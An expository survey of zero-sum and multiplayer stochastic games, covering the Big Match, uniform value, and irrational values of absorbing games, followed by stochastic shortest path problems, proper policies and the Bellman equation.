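With finitely many states and actions, the discounted values of a recursive game converge to Everett's value. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin gives an example where this fails with infinitely many. A single player picks a whole number n, receives 0 for about n steps, and then receives −1 per step for ever. Every choice gives a long-run average payoff of −1. But for any λ, the player can choose n so large that almost all the weight falls before the losses begin, so the discounted value is 0 for every λ.

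### The Big Match

Gillette's own example became known as the Big Match, although Oliu-Barton (2023), in *Absorbing games with irrational values*, credits it to Everett.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1* | 0* |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

As long as player I plays Bottom, she gets 1 when player II plays Right and 0 when player II plays Left. She can play Top only once. If player II plays Left at that stage, player I gets 1 for ever, and if player II plays Right, player I gets 0 for ever.

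Let player I play Top with probability x at every stage. Against a player II who always plays Left, g, q and qw all equal x, and the payoff is

x / (λ + (1 − λ)x).

Against a player II who always plays Right, g = 1 − x, q = x and qw = 0, so the payoff is

λ(1 − x) / (λ + (1 − λ)x).

These two payoffs add up to 1, so the smaller is largest when both are ½, which requires x = λ(1 − x), or x = λ/(1 + λ). Player II has no better reply than a constant action, because against a stationary strategy she faces an MDP with one active state, and some constant action is optimal in such an MDP. Player II can hold player I to ½ by tossing a fair coin at every stage, since Top then wins or loses with equal probability and Bottom gives an expected payoff of ½. The discounted value is therefore ½ for every λ.

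Player I's optimal strategy, however, depends on λ. For λ = 0.01 she plays Top with probability 1/101. If she keeps this strategy as the discount rate falls, player II replies with Right at every stage, and the payoff drops from 0.5 at λ = 0.01 to 0.091 at λ = 0.001 and 0.0099 at λ = 0.0001. The optimal probability of Top, λ/(1 + λ), goes to 0 with λ, so the limiting strategy is to play Bottom for ever. Player II then plays Left for ever, and the payoff is 0. In the undiscounted game, every stationary strategy of player I therefore guarantees only 0, although the discounted values are all ½.

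Letting the probability of Top depend on the stage number doesn't help player I. If these probabilities add up to infinity, player II plays Right forever, and the game is absorbed at payoff 0 with probability 1. If the sum is finite, player II plays Right until the remaining probabilities add up to less than ε, and Left from then on. Player I then wins with probability below ε, and otherwise her average payoff goes to 0.

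### A strategy with a counter

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968 with a strategy that depends on player II's past moves. In the version Renault presents, player I keeps a counter k, which starts at some whole number K. After each stage she adds 1 if player II played Right and subtracts 1 if player II played Left. At every stage she plays Top with probability 1/k².

If player II has often played Right, player I has earned a lot with Bottom and has little reason to risk Top. If player II has often played Left, player I has earned little, but player II is taking a risk, and the probability of Top rises. With K = 10, player I first plays Top with probability 1/100. If player II plays Left nine times in a row, the counter falls to 1 and player I plays Top for certain at the tenth stage, unless she has done so earlier. If player II always plays Right, the probabilities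 of Top are 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on, and player I has only a 10% chance of ever playing it.

To see what the strategy guarantees, count every stage before absorption as ½ and every stage after it as the frozen payoff. The claim is that, from a counter of k, this count is at least ½ − 1/(2k) in expectation at any future stage. Here is the calculation for k = 10, where the bound is 0.45:

- If player II plays Right, the game freezes at 0 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the counter is 11 and the bound is 0.4545. The average is 0.99·0.4545 = 0.45.
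- If player II plays Left, the game freezes at 1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the counter is 9 and the bound is 0.4444. The average is 0.01 + 0.99·0.4444 = 0.45.

The same cancellation happens for every k above 1 because the probability of Top is exactly 1/k². Player II cannot push the expectation below ½ − 1/(2K).

The real payoffs before absorption are 0s and 1s, not halves. But the counter never falls below 1 while the game is running, so Lefts can never outnumber Rights by more than K − 1. Player I's total before absorption is therefore at most (K − 1)/2 short of the count with halves. Over n stages her expected average is at least

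½ − 1/(2K) − (K − 1)/(2n).

For K = 10 and n = 900, this is 0.445. By choosing K large enough, she can get as close to ½ as she likes in every sufficiently long game, without knowing its length.

### An equation with too many solutions

The Shapley equation has exactly one solution when λ is positive, because its right-hand side is then a contraction. Sorin shows what goes wrong at λ = 0 with the following game, where b lies between 0 and 1:

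| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | 0* |
| **Bottom** | 1* | b |

Without discounting, the stage payoffs a and b drop out of the equation, which becomes

v = val [ v, 0 ; 1, v ].

For any v between 0 and 1, Bottom is at least as good as Top in both columns, so player I plays Bottom. Player II then chooses between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of v, and picks v. The value of the matrix is therefore v, so every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation. The Big Match has the same defect, since its equation v = val [ 1, 0 ; v, v ] also holds for all these numbers. At λ = 0 there is no penalty for staying in the game, and the equation does not include the payoffs the players receive while they stay.

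Kohlberg recovered this information in 1974 by looking at very small positive λ. He put a candidate f into the right-hand side of the discounted equation, subtracted f, divided by λ, and let λ go to 0. The result is positive for every f below the limit of the discounted values and negative for every f above it. In Sorin's game, for f strictly between 0 and 1 and small λ, the right-hand side is λb + (1 − λ)f. Subtracting f and dividing by λ gives b − f, which changes sign at b, so the limit value is b and does not depend on a. In the Big Match the right-hand side is (λ + (1 − λ)f)/(1 + λ), and the same steps give 1 − 2f, which changes sign at ½. Kohlberg used this test to prove that the discounted values of every finite absorbing game converge.

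### One value for all patient players

Blackwell proved in 1962 that an MDP has a stationary policy that is optimal for every λ below a certain threshold. A sufficiently patient decision maker can therefore use this policy without knowing the exact value of λ. The Big Match shows that no such theorem holds for stochastic games in general.

Truman Bewley and Kohlberg nevertheless proved in 1976 that the discounted values converge in every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. The conditions for a pair of stationary strategies to be optimal, and for a list of numbers to be the values, are finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in λ, the strategies and the values. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem allows the strategies to be eliminated, leaving polynomial conditions on λ and the values alone. For small λ, the value of each state is therefore a convergent series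 in powers of λ^(1/M) for some whole number M. In Everett-style games M can exceed 1. For instance, the value 1/(1 + √λ) from Renault's example expands as 1 − √λ + λ − …, with M = 2. The average values of the n-stage game converge to the same limit as n grows.

Convergence alone does not show that the players can secure the limit without knowing λ or n. A number v is the uniform value if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that secures v to within ε in all sufficiently long games. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has one. Their short announcement, *Stochastic games have a value* (1982), adds that the same strategies work in the infinite game, where the payoff is the long-run average. It also compares their theorem, in which the required length of the game does not depend on the opponent's strategy, with an independent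 result by Monash, in which it may.

Their strategy generalises the counter from the Big Match. In Renault's version, player I keeps a score. After each stage she adds the payoff she just received and a small bonus, then subtracts the discounted value of the current state. If the score falls below its starting level, she resets it to that level. She then plays a strategy that is optimal for a discount rate determined by the score. The rate is lower when the score is higher, so she gives more weight to the near future after bad payoffs than after good ones. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy fits this description, because playing Top with probability 1/k² is optimal in the Big Match for the discount rate 1/(k² − 1).

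A player who changes her discount rate during play may lose something with each change. Bewley and Kohlberg's result is essential for limiting these losses. Their series implies that the discounted values change by only a finite total amount as λ falls to 0, so a player who adjusts her rate in small steps loses little. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Renault's version of the strategy secures at least v − 8ε on average in every sufficiently long game.

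Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that the players must observe the stage payoffs for this to work, whereas in a discounted game they can ignore the past. They also list results showing that the value is robust to other ways of adding up payoffs. Ziliotto, for example, allowed any fixed sequence of weights on the stages and showed that the values approach the same limit when the weights vary little enough from one stage to the next. Sorin and Vigeral mention that the discounted values can fail to converge in games with infinitely many actions, and in finite games whose players see only signals about the state.

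### A formula for the value

The theorem of Mertens and Neyman proves that a value exists but gives no convenient way to calculate it. Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula in 2019. For absorbing games it follows from the payoff of a stationary pair,

V = (λg + (1 − λ)qw) / (λ + (1 − λ)q).

This fraction is awkward because the players' probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator. But V is at least z exactly when the numerator minus z times the denominator is at least 0, and that difference is an ordinary expected payoff in a matrix game with the entries

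W_λ(z)_ij = λg_ij + (1 − λ)q_ij·w_ij − z(λ + (1 − λ)q_ij).

If player I can secure V ≥ z, she can secure at least 0 in this matrix game, and the same argument works for player II. The discounted value therefore solves val W_λ(z) = 0, and it is the only solution because raising z lowers every entry of the matrix.

For the Big Match the matrix is

[ 1 − z, −z ; −λz, λ(1 − z) ],

and for z between 0 and 1 its value is λ(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ). Setting this to 0 gives z = ½. To find the value for patient players, divide by λ before letting λ go to 0. The result is 1 − 2z, the same expression as in Kohlberg's test.

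With n states, Cramer's rule expresses the payoff of a stationary pair as a ratio of two determinants, and the same method works. The matrix has one row for each way player I can choose an action in every state, and one column for each such choice by player II. The value of this matrix game, divided by λ^n, has a limit as λ goes to 0 that is positive for z below the value of the stochastic game and negative for z above it. Bisection therefore finds the value of the stochastic game by testing the sign at the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the sign change. This is fast for absorbing games, which have only one active state, but with ten states and two actions in each, the matrix has 1,024 rows. Nobody knows whether the value of a general stochastic game can be computed in polynomial time.

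### When every action pair can absorb

The formula becomes much simpler if every q_ij is positive. At λ = 0 the entries of the matrix are q_ij(w_ij − z), so the value is the solution of

val [ q_ij(w_ij − z) ] = 0.

Asadi and Chatterjee prove that this equation has a unique solution and that the discounted values converge to it. The solution is unique because raising z by d lowers every entry by at least d times the smallest absorption probability, so the value of the matrix strictly decreases. The stage payoffs g_ij don't appear because absorption is certain under every pair of strategies, and payoffs from finitely many stages have no weight in the long run. The condition fails in the Big Match because Bottom never absorbs. The corresponding matrix, [ 1 − z, −z ; 0, 0 ], has value 0 for every z between 0 and 1.

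A game from Oliu-Barton's paper shows how such equations lead to irrational values. If both players pick their first action, the payoff freezes at 2 with probability ½, and otherwise they receive a stage payoff of 0 and play again. If both pick their second action, it freezes at 2, and if their choices differ, it freezes at 1. Suppose player I picks her first action with probability p. Against player II's second action, her payoff is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Against player II's first action, the probability of absorption is 1 − p/2 per stage and the expected product qw is 1, so her long-run payoff is 1/(1 − p/2). These payoffs are equal when (2 − p)² = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.586 and a payoff of √2. By symmetry, player II can keep her payoff to at most √2 with the same probabilities. The square root arises because p affects both the frozen payoff and the chance of reaching it.

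### Which numbers can be values

A matrix game with rational entries has a rational value, but an absorbing game with rational data can have an irrational long-run value. Oliu-Barton gave the first known cases, which are this example and a game with three actions per player where each action pair either absorbs for certain or never does. The value of the three-action game, about 1.43, is the only real root of z³ − 5z² + 10z − 7.

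A real number is algebraic of degree m if m is the lowest degree of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. Rational numbers have degree 1 and √2 has degree 2. Oliu-Barton had shown earlier that the value of a rational absorbing game with m actions per player has degree at most m. This is because some square submatrix of W has a determinant that is a polynomial in z of degree at most m and is 0 when z is the value. Oliu-Barton and Guillaume Vigeral conjectured the converse and proved it for m = 2.

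Asadi and Chatterjee proved the full conjecture in September 2026, showing that the values of rational m × m absorbing games are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most m. Their games are recursive, and every action pair absorbs with positive probability. For a given number α, they look for two rational matrices A and Q, with all entries of Q positive, such that val(A − αQ) = 0. They set w_ij = A_ij/Q_ij and q_ij = Q_ij/N, where N is large enough to make the q_ij probabilities. The matrix with entries q_ij(w_ij − z) is (A − zQ)/N, which has value 0 at z = α.

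Here is how they obtain the matrices for α = ∛3 ≈ 1.442. Since α³ = 3, calculate with polynomials in z and replace z³ by 3 wherever it appears. Multiplying 1, z and z² by 1 + z + z² gives

1 + z + z², 3 + z + z² and 3 + 3z + z².

The coefficients of these polynomials are the columns of Q. Multiplying each of them by z once more gives the columns of A:

3 + z + z², 3 + 3z + z² and 3 + 3z + 3z².

With N = 4, this gives the following game, in which all stage payoffs before absorption are 0. Each cell contains the frozen payoff and the probability of absorption.

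| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, prob. ¼ | 1, prob. ¾ | 1, prob. ¾ |
| **Row 2** | 1, prob. ¼ | 3, prob. ¼ | 1, prob. ¾ |
| **Row 3** | 1, prob. ¼ | 1, prob. ¼ | 3, prob. ¼ |

Player I plays the rows with probabilities proportional to 1, α and α², or about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46. Against column 1, her long-run payoff qw/q is

(3 + α + α²) / (1 + α + α²).

This equals α, because α(1 + α + α²) = α + α² + α³ = α + α² + 3. The same calculation gives α against the other two columns. Player II uses the probabilities in reverse order and pays α on average against every row, so the value is α = ∛3.

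For other numbers α, the powers 1, z and z² may produce negative "probabilities". The main step of the proof shows that one can always replace these powers with other rational polynomials that make all the probabilities positive. The construction also depends on chance. If every action pair absorbs with certainty, the game lasts one stage and is an ordinary matrix game with a rational value. If some pairs absorb with certainty and the others never do, irrational values are possible, as Oliu-Barton's example with three actions shows, but there is still no full description of them.

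### Players whose interests are not opposed

Rogers proved that stationary equilibria exist when the players share a discount factor. For the long-run average payoff, the usual aim is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing her strategy alone.

Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that ε-equilibria exist in all two-player absorbing games, and Nicolas Vieille extended this to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000. In Vieille's construction, each player compares the frequencies of the other's actions with what the equilibrium prescribes, and threatens to punish deviations by playing a zero-sum game to minimise the other's payoff. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, extended the result to all bounded, measurable payoffs that stay the same when one removes the first stages of play. This covers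 the long-run average but not the discounted sum.

Three players can do things that two cannot. In a game that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze published in 1997, players A, B and C each decide at every stage whether to stop. The game ends as soon as anyone does, with these payoffs:

| Who stops | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
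| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C and A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No stationary equilibrium exists. If only A ever stopped, for example, C would get 0 but could get 1 by stopping. The players can instead take turns, with A stopping with probability ½ at the first stage, B at the second, C at the third, and so on in rotation. Their expected payoffs at the start are then 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A expects 1 whether she stops or waits, so she is willing to randomize, and no player can gain by stopping out of turn.

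Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. As of December 2026, the question is still open for general stochastic games with three players and for absorbing games with four or more. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (November 2026) lists equilibrium existence for three or more players among the field's open problems.

Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, narrow the gap for recursive absorbing games with any number of players in which all frozen payoffs are positive. They sort the combinations of actions that never absorb into groups by connecting any two that differ in only one player's action. A group is rectangular if it consists of all combinations that can be formed from a separate list of actions for each player. They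 prove that if no group is rectangular, an equilibrium payoff exists, meaning a limit of payoffs from ε-equilibria as ε goes to 0. With two players and two actions each, the condition holds if play continues unless both choose their second action, because the other three combinations form an L. The theorem does not cover games like that of A, B and C, where play continues only if everyone waits, because a single combination is always a rectangle.

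Such games, in which each player can only wait or stop and the payoffs don't change over time, are called quitting games. They always have an ε-equilibrium if the players can coordinate using a new public random number before each stage. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) study the more general stopping games, in which the payoffs may change with random events that everyone observes. They prove that every three-player stopping game in discrete time has an ε-equilibrium if the largest possible payoff has a finite expectation. For four or more players, their proof requires the observed events to stay random enough. A public fair coin toss at every stage is enough, because the players can use blocks of future tosses in place of the random numbers. A coin whose chance of heads halves at each stage is not enough, because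 it may well show only tails from some point on. In continuous time, even three-player stopping games can lack an ε-equilibrium.

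## Total cost until a target is reached (from 1962)

In Shapley's games every step may end the process, whatever the players do, so the total payment is finite. A single decision maker often has to bring about the end herself, by steering the process to a target. She pays for each step on the way and wants to get there at the lowest expected total cost. (Authors in this field minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. A cost of 1 is a reward of −1.)

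Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, trace the problem to a 1962 paper by J. H. Eaton and Lotfi Zadeh, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh treated the two positions together as the state. The pursuer therefore has to reach a fixed set of states, those in which the two positions are the same, even though the target keeps moving.

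Suppose, for example, five rooms form a ring. Every minute the target moves to one of the two neighbouring rooms, with probability ½ each. At the same time the pursuer stays where he is or moves to a neighbouring room. He catches the target if both are in the same room at the end of the minute. There are 25 pairs of positions, but only the distance between the pursuer and the target matters. Where the table shows two outcomes, each has probability ½.

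| Distance now | Pursuer moves towards the target | Pursuer stays | Pursuer moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance 1 | Capture or distance 2 | Distance 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Capture or distance 2 | Distance 1 or 2 | Distance 1 or 2 |

The best policy is to stay at distance 1 and move towards the target at distance 2. From distance 2, the chase then has an even chance of ending each minute, so the expected time t satisfies t = 1 + t/2, which gives 2 minutes. The expected time from distance 1 is also 1 + ½·2 = 2 minutes. Any other action would raise the expected time to 3 minutes.

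A pursuer who always moves towards the target never catches it from distance 1, because each minute he enters the room that the target has just left. From distance 2, the same policy catches the target with probability 1.

### Proper and improper policies

Eaton and Zadeh called a stationary policy proper if it reaches the target state with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Always moving towards the target is an improper policy because it fails from distance 1. In a model with finitely many states, a stationary policy is proper exactly when it has a positive probability of reaching the target from every state, and its expected hitting time is then finite.

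Eaton and Zadeh assumed that every step before the target has a positive expected cost. Later authors relaxed this assumption and gave the problem new names. Derman called it the first passage problem, Whittle called it transient programming, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis called it the stochastic shortest path problem. Sladký (1968), in *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě*, compared Eaton and Zadeh's iterative method with linear programming.

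The name "stochastic shortest path" comes from the special case without chance, where the states are the nodes of a graph and each action follows an arc to another node. The theory of shortest paths allowed some arcs to have negative lengths, but the theory of undiscounted MDPs required all costs to have the same sign. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis removed this restriction, using two assumptions:

- At least one policy is proper.
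- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

In a graph, these assumptions mean that a path leads from every node to the target and that every cycle that avoids the target has positive total length, although individual arcs may have negative length. The model does not cover targets that no policy is certain to reach. The pursuit problem satisfies both assumptions because every minute costs 1 and the pursuer has a policy that always ends the chase.

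### Why there is one solution

The Bellman equation for this problem is

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a)·J(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the expected cost of action a in state s, and J is 0 at the target. Write BJ for the list of numbers on the right-hand side, one per state, and B_πJ for the same list when policy π picks the actions. Applying B_π to J n times gives π's expected cost over n steps plus the expected value of J at the state then reached. Raising J in some states can never lower BJ or B_πJ.

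With finitely many actions, the argument of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis goes as follows:

1. If π is proper, applying B_π repeatedly to any list J gives π's total cost, J_π. The process is almost certain to be at the target after many steps, so the expected value of J at the state reached goes to 0. J_π is therefore the only solution of J = B_πJ.
2. If some list J satisfies J ≥ B_πJ in every state, then π is proper. Applying B_π repeatedly shows that J is at least π's expected cost over n steps plus a bounded remainder, for every n. An improper policy would violate this, because its cost grows without limit from some state.
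3. The Bellman equation has at most one solution. Suppose J and J′ both solve it, and let π and π′ be policies that attain the minimum for J and J′. Both policies are proper by step 2, so J and J′ are their costs. Since J = BJ ≤ B_π′J, applying B_π′ repeatedly shows that J ≤ J′. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives J′ ≤ J.
4. The equation has a solution. Start with any proper policy π, and in each state switch to the action that minimises the right-hand side for J_π. The new policy π′ satisfies B_π′J_π ≤ J_π, so it is proper and costs no more than π. Repeat this with π′. Each round lowers the cost of some state until BJ_π = J_π, and this must happen eventually because there are only finitely many policies.
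5. Value iteration, which applies B again and again, converges to this solution from any starting list. Let J⁺ be the cost of the final policy from step 4 if every step cost an extra δ. Repeatedly applying B to J⁺ gives a falling sequence, and applying it to J_π − δ gives a rising one. The limits of both solve the Bellman equation, so both are J_π. If δ is large enough, the starting list lies between J_π − δ and J⁺, and value iteration squeezes it to the same limit.

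The solution is also the optimal cost. If J starts at 0 everywhere, n rounds of value iteration give the lowest possible expected cost over n steps, so no policy can have a total cost below the limit. The procedure in step 4 is a standard algorithm called policy iteration.

Unlike Shapley's proof, this argument doesn't need B to be a contraction. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one active state, where staying costs 1 per step and going to the target costs 2. Here BJ = min(1 + J, 2). B adds 1 to any starting value below 1, so the gap between two such values doesn't shrink. Value iteration takes 12 rounds to reach the correct cost of 2 from −10 and 1,000,002 rounds from −1,000,000, but only one round from any value above 1. Eric Hansen's *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) proves more generally that B behaves like a contraction when value iteration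 starts from the cost of a proper policy.

### Staying for free

Now let staying cost nothing, and let stopping cost 1. An agent who stays forever pays 0, so the optimal cost is 0. The only proper policy is to stop, which costs 1. Staying is improper and its cost is finite, which violates the second assumption. The Bellman equation is

J = min(J, 1).

Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, use this example to show what then goes wrong. Every number up to 1 solves the equation. If value iteration starts at one of these numbers, it stays there. If it starts above 1, it moves to 1, the cost of stopping. Policy iteration may also get stuck. If it starts with stopping, both actions appear to cost 1, so the algorithm need not switch.

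Adding a small cost per step or discounting slightly makes the solution unique, but the two changes give different solutions. If every step before the target costs an extra δ > 0, staying forever has infinite cost, and the optimal cost is 1 + δ, which tends to 1 as δ goes to 0. If the agent instead discounts by γ < 1, the equation becomes J = min(γJ, 1), whose only solution is 0, however close γ is to 1. The Bellman equation alone does not determine whether the agent is allowed to stay forever, so she has to decide that separately.

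The equation can also fail when stopping is best. Suppose stopping pays the agent 1, a cost of −1, and staying is still free. The optimal cost is −1, but every number less than or equal to −1 solves J = min(J, −1). Even at the correct value of −1, both actions attain the minimum, so an agent who uses the equation to choose may postpone stopping forever and never collect the payment.

### The smallest and largest solutions

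J* is the optimal cost over all policies, and Ĵ is the lowest cost that proper policies can achieve or approach. In the free-stay example, J* = 0 and Ĵ = 1. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) shows that when all costs are nonnegative, J* and Ĵ are the smallest and largest solutions of the Bellman equation in a suitable class of functions. With finitely many states, finite costs and at least one proper policy, this class consists of all nonnegative functions J with J = 0 at the target.

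Ralph Strauch had shown in 1966 that J* is the smallest nonnegative solution. No solution J in the class exceeds Ĵ. Because J solves the Bellman equation, it is at most the expected cost of following a proper policy for n steps plus the expected value of J at the state reached. As n grows, the last term goes to 0, because J is bounded and the process reaches the target with probability 1. J is therefore at most the cost of every proper policy, and hence at most Ĵ.

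To show that Ĵ solves the equation, Bertsekas adds a cost δ to every step before the target. An improper policy then has infinite cost from some state, while the cost of a proper policy rises only by δ·E_π[T]. As δ goes to 0, the optimal costs of the modified problems fall to Ĵ, and their Bellman equations converge to the original one.

The starting list determines which solution value iteration finds. With finitely many actions, value iteration converges to J* from 0. It converges to Ĵ from any list in the class that is at least Ĵ. With finitely many states and a proper policy, J* and Ĵ are equal if J* is positive at every state outside the target. Bertsekas and Yu therefore propose merging all states where J* = 0 with the target, which removes the difficulty if the goal is to compute J*.

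When there are infinitely many states, the restriction to a class of functions is essential. In a special case of an example by Bertsekas, a gambler with x coins stakes them all on each fair toss until he is ruined. Every toss has zero cost, so J* = Ĵ = 0. But J(x) = x also solves the Bellman equation, because ½·2x + ½·0 = x. The gambler is ruined after two tosses on average, yet the expected value of J stays at x because long runs of wins, though unlikely, lead to enormous fortunes. The class excludes this solution because J is unbounded. In *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016), Bertsekas extends the idea to "regular" policies, which play the role of proper policies in more general problems.

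### Totals that do not exist

Suppose a clerk lends out a coin, gets it back the next day, and repeats this forever. Her costs are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, and her running total is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Adding up the positive and negative costs separately gives ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The total cost can instead be defined as the highest number that the running total keeps returning to (its upper limit), which is 1, or the lowest (its lower limit), which is 0. Bertsekas and Yu use the upper limit, while Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use the lower one.

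Each of these conventions gives every policy a total, but the total may not satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the clerk starts by lending a coin or by getting one back. If she starts by getting one back, her running total is −1, 0, −1, 0, …, with an upper limit of 0. The Bellman equation then gives a cost of ½·1 + ½·0 = ½ before the toss. But the expected running total is 0 at every step, so the cost under the upper-limit convention is 0. Bertsekas and Yu construct a similar problem, with seven states besides the target, in which even the optimal cost does not satisfy the equation.

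The older theory avoids this by requiring all rewards to have the same sign. In positive dynamic programming, which David Blackwell studied in 1965, all rewards are at least 0. In negative dynamic programming, which Strauch studied a year later, all rewards are at most 0, so all costs are at least 0. The running total then moves in only one direction, so it always has a limit, possibly infinite. The optimal value satisfies the Bellman equation in both cases.

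The sign still matters when choosing a policy. With nonnegative costs, any stationary policy that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation for J* is optimal. With nonnegative rewards, a stationary policy that attains the corresponding maximum may not be optimal, as in the example of the agent who never collects her payment for stopping.

Stochastic shortest path problems allow costs of both signs because proper policies reach the target. With finitely many states and bounded costs, the expected positive and negative parts of the total cost are each at most a constant times E_π[T], which is finite under a proper policy, so their difference is well defined. An improper policy may never reach the target, but the second assumption gives it infinite total cost from some state, so it cannot be optimal.

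### Discounted problems always end

As in Shapley's games, a discount factor of γ can stand for a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at each step. If stopping counts as reaching the target, every policy is proper. If the original problem never ends, the expected hitting time is 1/(1 − γ) under every policy. Discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions are therefore a special case of stochastic shortest path problems.

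Hansen warns that adding a discount factor to a problem with a real target may change the best policy, because a policy that never reaches the target then has a finite cost. Suppose staying costs 1 per step and reaching the target costs 12. Without discounting, the agent should go to the target. With γ = 0.9, staying forever costs only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent should stay.

### Turning total cost into discounted cost

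Every discounted problem is a shortest path problem, but the converse needs a condition. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (Feinberg and Huang, 2015) gives one, building on a 1969 result that Arthur Veinott attributed to Alan Hoffman. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a single number K must bound the expected time to the target from every state under every stationary policy. This holds exactly when all stationary policies are proper.

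Let m(s) be the longest expected time to the target that any stationary policy can produce from state s. Then m(s) ≥ 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a)·m(s′) for every action a, where the sum leaves out the target. If K > 1, the discounted problem has

- the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/K,
- the costs c(s, a)/m(s), and
- the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a)·m(s′)/(γ·m(s)) between states outside the target.

From any state, these probabilities sum to at most (1 − 1/m(s))/γ, which is at most 1 because m(s) ≤ K. Any remaining probability leads to a cemetery state. Along a path, the factors m cancel except at the starting state, so a policy's cost in the original problem is m(s) times its discounted cost in the new one. The same actions are therefore optimal in both.

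The man who walks between his home and a bar shows how this works. His expected times from corners 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4 and 3 steps, so K = 4 and γ = ¾. If each step costs 1, the new problem looks like this:

| Corner | New cost per step | Moves in the new problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | To corner 2 with probability 8/9, otherwise to the cemetery state |
| 2 | 1/4 | To corner 1 or 3 with probability ½ each |
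| 3 | 1/3 | To corner 2 with probability 8/9, otherwise to the cemetery state |

The discounted cost is 1 from every corner. For example, the cost from corner 1 is 1/3 + ¾·(8/9)·1 = 1. Multiplying by m gives back the expected times of 3, 4 and 3.

This also explains why B is a contraction when all policies are proper. If two lists differ by at most D·m(s) in every state s, then after one application of B they differ by at most D·(m(s) − 1), which is at most (1 − 1/K)·D·m(s). The differences relative to m therefore shrink by a constant factor. No such measure exists for the example where staying costs 1 and going to the target costs 2, although it satisfies both of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's assumptions. Assuming that all policies are proper makes proofs easier, but Hansen calls this assumption often unrealistic. Bhatnagar (2023), for example, makes it in *The Reinforce Policy Gradient Algorithm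 Revisited* for all the policies that a learning algorithm searches.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no K even if every stationary policy is proper. Bertsekas and Yu describe a blackmailer who demands an amount u between 0 and 1 at each step. He receives u, and the process then ends with probability u². If he always demands the same u, the process lasts 1/u² steps on average, so he collects 1/u in total on average. Demanding 0.1 each time gives him an average of 10, and demanding 0.01 gives him 100. No stationary policy is best, because he can always increase his average total by demanding less each time.

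Feinberg and Huang extend the reduction to infinitely many states. They allow the bounds on costs and expected times to grow with a weight function on the states, but require the costs and transitions to depend on the actions in a suitably continuous way. Their model also covers populations, where one individual can have several successors and the "probabilities" may add up to more than 1. For finite models, the reduction carries over known limits on the running time of policy iteration, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of K·log K times the number of state-action pairs. Feinberg and Huang also show how to convert an average-cost problem into a discounted one if its costs are bounded and the expected time to hit some fixed state is bounded over all starting states and stationary policies.

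### Two players

The pursuit problem becomes a game if the target can choose where to go. In *Finite state stochastic games* (1969), Kushner and Chamberlain studied a game in which a pursuer tries to capture an evader, who tries to delay capture. In *Stochastic shortest path games* (1999), Patek and Bertsekas extended the stochastic shortest path model to two players. One tries to reach the target at the lowest expected cost, and the other tries to maximize that cost. They did not require the costs to be positive.

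In the ring of five rooms, an evader can escape forever. Whether she is one or two rooms from the pursuer, she only has to step in the direction that lengthens the shorter arc between them, into a room he cannot reach in the same minute. The pursuer's best policy against a random target, which took 2 minutes on average, never catches her if she does this. In a game, the minimising player therefore needs a strategy that reaches the target whatever the opponent does, and a policy that is proper in the one-player sense may not do so. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) connects these games with Q-learning, a method for estimating the values of actions from experience.

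## Probability of avoiding a failure set (from 1992)

In a stochastic shortest path problem, at least one policy is certain to reach the target. Often there is no such policy, because a ship may sink before it reaches port, or a robot may fall before it crosses the room. We can then value a policy by its probability of success, which depends only on hitting times. Let T_fail be the hitting time of a failure set and T_goal the hitting time of a goal set. Two values are common:

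- The safety value is P(T_fail = ∞), the probability that the process never enters the failure set.
- The reach-avoid value is P(T_goal < T_fail), the probability that it reaches the goal before it fails.

A path that never enters the target set or the failure set counts as a success for safety but a failure for reach-avoid. When every path is certain to end in one of the two sets, the two values are equal. For example, if the man who walks between his home and a bar succeeds by reaching the bar and fails by reaching home, both values are ¼ from corner 1.

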